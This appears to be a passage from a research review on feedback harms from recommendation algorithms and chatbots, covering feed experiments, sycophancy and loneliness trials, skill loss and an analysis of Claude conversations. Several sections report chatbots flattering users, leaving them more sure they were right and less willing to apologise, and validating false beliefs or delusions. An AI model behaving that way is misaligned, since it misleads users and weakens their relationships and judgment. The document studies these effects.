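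*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering helps at first by removing noisy examples, but that over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier is biased, the model therefore moves away from the truth, even though every training example has passed the check.

### Fewer public answers and more similar writing

Chatbots can also reduce the supply of new human text. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. They compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had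 fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The quality of posts, judged by users' votes, didn't change significantly, and experienced users cut back about as much as newcomers, so ChatGPT was replacing more than beginners' questions.

A programmer who gets a correct answer in a private chat has little reason to post the question publicly, so nobody else can find the exchange later. The chatbot's developer may still have it in its logs, in which case the loss falls mainly on the public and other developers. This study also covers only half the loop, because it measured the fall in public data but not the effect on later models.

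The human text that remains may also become more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He asked people to write essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT (a version trained on human feedback) or without help. Essays by different people were more similar when written with InstructGPT, but not with GPT-3. The increase in similarity came mainly from the sentences InstructGPT contributed, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed just as varied.

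Doshi and Hauser found a similar trade-off for short stories in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had access to ideas from GPT-4, but those stories were more alike. An editor judging one story at a time would have reason to welcome the AI's help. Neither experiment trained a new model on the texts. They are good evidence that AI-assisted texts converge, but only weak evidence that people's own writing does, because neither tested whether people went on writing alike without the AI.

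## Field experiments on recommendation algorithms

Social media feeds are a good test case for harm caused by individually acceptable steps. Platforms mostly apply their content rules to one post at a time, but a feed of only permitted posts can still change its reader, depending on which posts the algorithm selects. The simulations described earlier had to assume how people respond to that selection. Field experiments measure the response by giving randomly chosen users of a real platform a different feed.

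### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, while the algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and changed the order. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 active US users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

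The first two columns of figures below are for people who started on the chronological feed. The last two give effects in percentage points.

| Measure | Stayed chronological | Moved to algorithm | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
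| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shifts in opinion seem to come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats' views hardly changing.

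X's algorithm favoured posts that attract reactions. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 22% in the chronological feed, while news organisations wrote 11%, compared with 27%. Conservative posts made up 34% of the political content, compared with 31% in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues didn't check whether the posts broke X's rules, but an algorithm can replace news reports with activists' opinions even if every post follows the rules.

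The experiment shows that a feed can change its readers' opinions, but not that it harmed them. A more conservative opinion is not in itself a worse outcome, and the participants' satisfaction with life didn't change significantly.

### Why switching off changed so little

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. The estimate for switching it off was 0.02 in the same direction, give or take about 0.04, which rules out a full reversal. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of movement, because about three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison. If people's views depended only on the feed they were currently reading, switching the algorithm off should have moved them back.

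Gauthier and colleagues attribute the effect to people following conservative activists whom the algorithm had introduced to them. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these activists keep appearing in it after the algorithm is turned off. To test this, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who had never switched. This was a 60% difference, which implies shares of about 24% and 15%.

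This is direct evidence of a persistent state. The list of followed accounts changes in response to the algorithm's outputs, remains when the algorithm is switched off, and shapes what the user sees next. The evidence that opinions persist is less direct, because the researchers never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it.

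Persistence is a problem for any test that only takes a system away. Write *Y* for some outcome, such as a person's position on the index. Then

$$Y_{\text{on}}-Y_{\text{removed}}=(Y_{\text{on}}-Y_{\text{never}})-(Y_{\text{removed}}-Y_{\text{never}})$$

A removal test measures a system's full effect minus the part that remains after removal. If all of the effect remains, the result is zero, however large the effect was. For the same reason, a trial that takes a chatbot away from its regular users can underestimate the chatbot's effect.

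### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

The best-known evidence that feed algorithms don't change political attitudes comes from experiments that removed the algorithm. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election campaign. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Yet the researchers detected no effect on users' polarisation or political attitudes.

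In a companion experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much content people saw from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Other teams limited reshared posts or removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched X's algorithm off, but they did find one when they switched it on. Meta's results are therefore compatible with a lasting influence from participants' earlier years of using the algorithm, but they don't show that it exists, since nobody ran the switching-on experiment on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook accounts reduced polarisation. This result fits their explanation, because deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow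 as well as from the algorithm.

The baseline in Meta's chronological-feed experiment was also unusual for part of the study. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the researchers were then comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that Facebook didn't normally use.

### Four experiments on a copy of YouTube

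Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the effect of adding slanted recommendations. They built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in total. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from recommendations taken from the real YouTube. Each time, a balanced algorithm offered two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed.

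The slanted algorithm changed what people watched but had little effect on their attitudes. Most effects on policy attitudes, trust in the media and affective polarisation were indistinguishable from zero. The main exceptions, in one of the three experiments, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They also found some effects of the opening video on moderates, so the attitude questions could detect persuasion.

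The two algorithms differed only modestly in practice. Among people with strong views, the slanted algorithm raised the share of chosen videos that matched their side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Over four choices, this is less than half a video per person. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

The fourth experiment looked for a "rabbit hole" effect, in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Which sequence they watched made no detectable difference to their attitudes. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's actual recommendations didn't become more extreme from one video to the next. They stress that their results don't rule out effects from months of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

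### Separating the viewer from the algorithm

Someone who watches a lot of extreme videos may be following recommendations or looking for those videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated these explanations with automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then continued with the person's real history for 60 more, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar. The researchers define the user's preference as

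$$\hat y^{\text{pref}}=y^{\text{expr}}-y^{\text{alg}}$$

where *y*^expr is how partisan the person's real viewing was and *y*^alg is how partisan it was for a bot that followed the recommendations.

On average, following YouTube's recommendations under each of the three rules led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices did, especially for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. YouTube's sidebar adapted quickly to new behaviour, unlike the lists of followed accounts on X.

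This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations weren't pushing these viewers towards more partisan videos at the time of the study, which used histories from 2021 and 2022. But the method takes each person's tastes as given, so if recommendations in 2018 had given someone a taste for far-right channels, the formula would count that taste as the person's own preference. Bots also have no opinions, so this kind of audit can't show whether watching the videos changes anyone's mind.

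*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) found a feedback loop among real viewers. In a month-long trial, a browser extension played videos from balanced news channels in the background for some of the 2,142 frequent users who took part. It ran for two weeks and changed their viewing histories without requiring them to watch anything. YouTube then recommended more news to them, and they watched more of it, which led to more news recommendations. Recommendations influenced viewing more strongly than viewing influenced recommendations, and the increase in news lasted after the extension stopped. A banner reminding people of the benefits of news had no observable effect.

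The trial found no effect on political participation, polarisation or the accuracy of people's beliefs. It therefore shows feedback without evidence of harm, and the researchers considered the loop that it strengthened to be beneficial.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

Some experiments keep the algorithm but change what it promotes. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, they increased or reduced how many of these posts 1,256 users saw. Either change shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

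In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

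The effect is still very small, at 0.027 standard deviations on the main polarisation index. With ten main outcomes, one could fairly easily pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, although the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X, so showing people less divisive content doesn't always reduce the time they spend on a platform.

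Ranking by engagement uses people's reactions as a measure of what they want to see, so a click can count in favour of a post that made the reader feel worse. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Milli and colleagues in which Twitter users reported feeling angry or sad when viewing the political tweets recommended to them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users with the values those users said they held. They trace the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with.

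Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a trial on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For the eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 users had either an engagement-ranked feed or one of two alternatives. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking increased political content and moral outrage by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users on the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how much other people disapproved of toxic posts.

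The feed changed what users believed about other people, but it didn't significantly change their own posting, liking and sharing, so the trial found no sign that the new beliefs fed back into the network through users' behaviour. After the election, users of a third feed, which limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters, enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

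### Why the results differ

| Change to the feed | Length of exposure | Political attitudes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Views on issues, but not affective polarisation |
| X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None |
| Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms switched off | 3 months | None |
| Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube | 23 minutes | Almost none |
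| More news in YouTube's recommendations | 2 weeks | None |
| More or fewer hostile political posts on X | 10 days | Affective polarisation, by 2 points |
| Five alternative rankings on three platforms | 6 months | Affective polarisation, by 1.5 points |

Length of exposure can't explain all of the results, since one change had an effect after ten days and another had none after three months. It could still explain the results from the copy of YouTube, where people watched for less than half an hour.

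Results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are harder to shift than views on current events. If they had asked only about partisanship and polarisation, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. But the reranking trials show that feelings about the parties can shift when an experiment directly targets hostile posts. Some of the studies with null results may also have missed small effects. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for switching the algorithm on has a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect Stray and colleagues found, though the two teams used different indices.

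Differences between platforms probably also play a part. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in what TikTok recommended to bots, and checks that differences in engagement don't explain it. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* finds the opposite lean on YouTube, using 360 bots. An algorithm that promotes both sides equally might leave average opinion unchanged while still affecting individuals. But platform differences aren't needed to explain Meta's null results, because switching the algorithm off didn't change attitudes on X either. The direction of the change is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Switching an algorithm off changed no attitudes on any of these platforms, and the clearest effects came from altering how much partisan or hostile content people saw.

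### Effects on everyone, and over years

All of these trials compare people who use the same platform at the same time, or a copy of it. Suppose that a person's outcome depends both on their own feed and on everybody else's:

$$y_i=a\,d_i+b\,\bar d$$

Here *d*ᵢ is 1 if person *i* has the algorithmic feed and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is the share of all users who have it. Moving a few thousand people to another feed hardly changes d̄, so the experiment measures *a*. Switching the algorithm off for everyone would change the outcome by *a* + *b*. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, people on chronological feeds read those posts too. That effect is part of *b*, and comparing the two groups cancels it out.

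In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Munger quotes the Meta researchers acknowledging that their design cannot measure these "general equilibrium" effects. Munger adds that even an experiment that large can't alter a platform's history or its effects on the people who create content. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because less polarised users share less polarising posts. Their experiment couldn't test this or detect the kind of homogenisation seen in simulations, where a recommender changes the whole market.

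Slow effects are also hard to detect because each step can be small. If a 23-minute session moved someone by 0.01 on Liu and colleagues' scale, their experiments could not reliably detect the shift. If such shifts accumulated without fading, 25 sessions would move that person a quarter of the way from the most liberal position to the most conservative. The shifts may well fade, or later videos may cancel them out, but a single-session experiment can't show whether that happens. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is long enough for users to adjust to a new ranking, because industry experience suggests this takes about three months. That may be true of how people use a feed, but political loyalties and the habits of a profession such as journalism could take much longer to change.

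## Randomised experiments on people who use chatbots for days or weeks

Much of the evidence on chatbot sycophancy comes from single sessions, which have the same limits as the short experiments on feeds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

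In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. The effects were larger in these experiments and didn't depend significantly on whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or on whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were keener to use the system again.

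Cheng and colleagues warn that this could start a feedback loop, because developers who train on engagement would reward sycophancy. But they measured nothing after the session ended, so their study doesn't show whether the extra conviction lasted until the next day, or after a talk with the other person in the conflict.

### The choice of baseline

The psychologist Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), objects to calling these results harm without asking what the chatbot replaces. In one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to reply as someone who found the user's actions unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues also report that AI models affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Someone with a conflict at work is more likely to confide in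 a spouse or a friend, who may be at least as sycophantic as the chatbot. Tappin accepts that the experiments measure the effect of more sycophancy against less, but they don't measure the effect of adopting chatbots.

That effect is an average over everything the chatbot replaces. If *w*ₖ is the share of chats that replace activity *k*, and *Y* is some outcome such as loneliness, then

$$\text{effect}=\sum_k w_k\,\big(Y_{\text{chatbot}}-Y_k\big)$$

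Suppose a chat leaves people 2 points less lonely than sitting alone would, but 3 points lonelier than seeing a friend would. If 70% of chats replace time alone and the rest replace time with friends, the chats reduce loneliness by half a point on average. If the split is 50–50, they increase it by half a point. Because the chatbot is identical in both cases, an evaluation of its replies would give the same result.

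The alternatives to using a chatbot can also change. Tappin points out that once everybody uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to one. A trial that varies one person's use can't capture this, and the feed experiments have the same limitation.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a milder comparison and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical agreement could do harm. For the neutral version, a second model call stripped any remaining validation from each reply.

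People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among those who talked to the neutral one. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group. The time they spent with other people did not detectably change.

These effects are small, and three of the trial's four primary outcomes showed no significant difference: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure, though preregistered. The trial could only compare it between one chatbot and another, because the no-AI group didn't fill in the weekly surveys. The 5.51 therefore doesn't show that people would have been more satisfied without a chatbot.

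The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot had no more information about the user in the twelfth session than in the first. Users still felt increasingly understood by it, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic version. Any cumulative change must therefore have been in the users, who perhaps came to trust the chatbot or got used to confiding in it. With an assistant that stores information about its users between conversations, the assistant's responses could change over time too.

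Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because people had begun to compare others with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This smaller gap statistically accounts for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomise the gap itself, but a shorter experiment with 592 people supports it. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt less need to keep talking about the problem. The researchers also tested another explanation, that the chatbot turns people against those they complain about, but a single conversation did not increase blame among 1,099 people.

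The trial fixed the number of conversations, so people who came to like the chatbot more couldn't use it more. In a separate experiment, 500 people had three turns with each unlabelled version and then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Together, the two experiments show the separate parts of a feedback loop, in which using the AI makes people more inclined to take problems to it and people prefer the version with the stronger effect. No experiment has yet followed the same people through the whole loop.

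Some of the sycophantic chatbot's replies also broke a reasonable rule. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and a reviewer could have spotted the sycophancy in single replies, though much of what the chatbot wrote could satisfy a ban on false statements.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Trials of chatbots as company have found both benefits and harms. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found the clearest benefits. In one experiment, which Tappin summarises, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 and talking to a stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities didn't reduce it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* adds that a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness more than a merely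 helpful one, and that a useless one had no effect.

Relief after a chat may not last, however. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial at the University of British Columbia in which 296 new students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's news page on the trial (2026), students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, and the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But after the two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Measuring mood after each conversation would have made the chatbot look better than the journal, although the two did equally well on loneliness.

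*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared 21 days of using the companion app Replika with 21 days of playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, but it had only 183 participants and could easily have missed effects as small as those in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but the researchers didn't randomise how humanlike it seemed, so this link may not be causal.

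In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365 and reports that the AI group found the conversations pleasant. Participants could therefore have rated every conversation highly and still had a worse month.

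| Chatbot use | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-minute chat | YouTube or sitting with one's thoughts | Fell only with the chatbot |
| One 15-minute chat | Chatting with a stranger online | Fell about equally |
| Daily chats for 2 weeks | A one-sentence journal | No different |
| Daily chats for 2 weeks | Texting another student | Fell only with the student |
| Daily chats for 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
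| Daily personal chats for 4 weeks | Life as usual | Rose with the chatbot |

Chatbots do best when compared with solitary activities and when researchers measure loneliness straight afterwards, and worst when compared with ordinary life over a month. Because the comparison, the duration and the chatbot all change together across these trials, they can't show which matters most. The French control group also had no daily task. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", and a daily instruction to talk about oneself might do some of that without any AI. A third group that discussed the same subjects with a friend, or wrote about them at length, would help to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the instruction.

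### Why heavy users may do worse

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who sent more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT by text or voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

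The second finding is not evidence that heavy use made people lonelier, because the researchers didn't decide who used the chatbot heavily. If chatbots had no effect, but lonely people used them for 20 minutes a day and everyone else for five, heavy users would still be lonelier at the end of the month, just as they were at the beginning. Adjusting for initial loneliness helps only partly, since a break-up in the second week could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The null result suggests that the differences between versions mattered little, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using any version had an effect.

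Loneliness and chatbot use may also drive each other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's 12-month study of 2,149 people. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for company, and that use predicted later loneliness. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so could a third cause, such as moving to a new city. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use chatbots, and only 979 people answered all four surveys.

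### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Few participants used AI mainly for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

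Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. For a typical participant, that is like going from lonelier than 50% of the others to lonelier than 46%. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their working hours didn't change significantly. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. The researchers found no effect on emotional state at either point.

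Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small exchanges between people. Without AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with coworkers. But only 7.7% of the written comments explicitly mentioned turning to people for something the AI would otherwise have provided, and 42% reported little or no change in social life.

If this explanation is right, replies with nothing wrong in them can cause the harm. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe they would once have phoned their sister about. The recipe is accurate and the dinner turns out well, but they have lost the phone call, and the transcript doesn't show that. A stricter rule about truth, tone or flattery wouldn't prevent this, because a better recipe would still replace the call.

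Whether the added loneliness counts as harm depends on what people got in exchange. Everybody in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which suggests its help was worth no more than that to them. But $40 a week is a lot to pay for software, and somebody might reasonably choose to be slightly lonelier to keep it, although it is harder to call that a choice if they don't know about the loneliness.

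Of the trials with chatbot users, this one comes closest to showing that individually acceptable replies can cause harm. The replies probably complied with most ordinary rules, though the researchers didn't audit them, and people were lonelier with AI than without it. The trial offers less evidence of feedback. A loop would exist if users who asked other people for help less often ended up with fewer people to ask, and so turned to AI even more. Participants who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from stopping, as we would expect if the harm built up gradually, but long-standing users may differ in other ways. The effect didn't depend on how much time people spent on AI each day.

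The estimate has some weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better for it. In the 14-day group 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. A rough calculation suggests that dropout alone could explain the result only if the extra people who left the one-day group had become about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could have made a borderline result statistically significant. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by analysing all the survey waves together, although an analysis closer to the plan gave similar estimates.

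As with X's algorithm, a removal trial would miss any part of the effect that lasts. Still, taking AI away lowered loneliness in this trial and adding it raised loneliness in the French one, even though this trial concerned mostly practical use and the French one personal conversations.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

Skill is easier to study than loneliness, because researchers can take the AI away and set a test. In the fraction experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people practised with a GPT-5 sidebar that already had the answers, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of those problems, against 74% for people who had never had the AI. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the AI could have helped weaker participants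 avoid exclusion, which would have widened the gap.

The second experiment fixed this by selecting people with a test before anyone used the AI. The difference shrank to 71% for people who had used AI against 77% for the others. The AI users also skipped more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that brief AI help reduces performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

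The losses were concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The people in these groups probably differed from the start in ways that a three-question pretest couldn't detect, so this comparison can't establish that hints are harmless. People who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, far more than the control group, and access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to explain the difference.

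*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar drawback in a small trial with 55 participants. Right after the session, 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who used ChatGPT. At a later retention quiz, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The group without AI also scored higher on that quiz overall, which is relevant because recalling a line doesn't show that someone can write one.

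In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, again without AI, they scored 3.9 points higher and wrote better essays.

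Time may be part of the explanation. On the third programming task, the ChatGPT group took 5.9 minutes on average and the others 11.4, so AI users spent much less time with the material. Contractor and Reyes gave all students the same amount of time, and those who saved time on writing used some of it to read and search. How students used the AI probably matters too. Most students given AI asked it to explain concepts. The few who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but that advantage had disappeared a week later. Since students chose how to use it, this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers.

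Other trials also suggest that the design of the help matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with a basic GPT-4 tutor. They did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. A version that gave hints reduced the harm. The same review describes a trial in which an AI coached 968 people in empathic communication by commenting on their attempts rather than doing the task for them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

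Scores with AI are a poor guide to these outcomes. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's performance while using AI systematically overestimated how well they later did alone. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but participants had again chosen whether to ask.

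Most of these trials measure how much learning AI users missed, since the comparison group practised while the AI did some of the users' work. They provide less evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The trials also don't test the loop in Huang and Vishnoi's model, in which people delegate more after their skill falls, because participants lose access to the AI at the point when they could have chosen to delegate more.

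## Records of deployed assistants in use

In chatbot trials, researchers choose who gets which version, and most trials end within weeks. Logs from deployed assistants cover far more people, who use the assistants for their own reasons and sometimes for years. Logs can show how often a pattern occurs and how it develops, but they rarely show how the same people would have fared without the assistant.

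### One week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for these outcomes, on a scale from none to severe. The rates in the last column come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

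| What could be distorted | Example of mild potential | Example of severe potential | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |
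| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate for beliefs is 0.076%, which would be about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with an assumed 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

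When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude seldom made things up. It more often validated what the user already thought, and most of these conversations escalated as the user built on each confirmation. The formal model of belief spirals predicts this pattern, but the pattern could also arise if people start with an elaborate theory and reveal it gradually.

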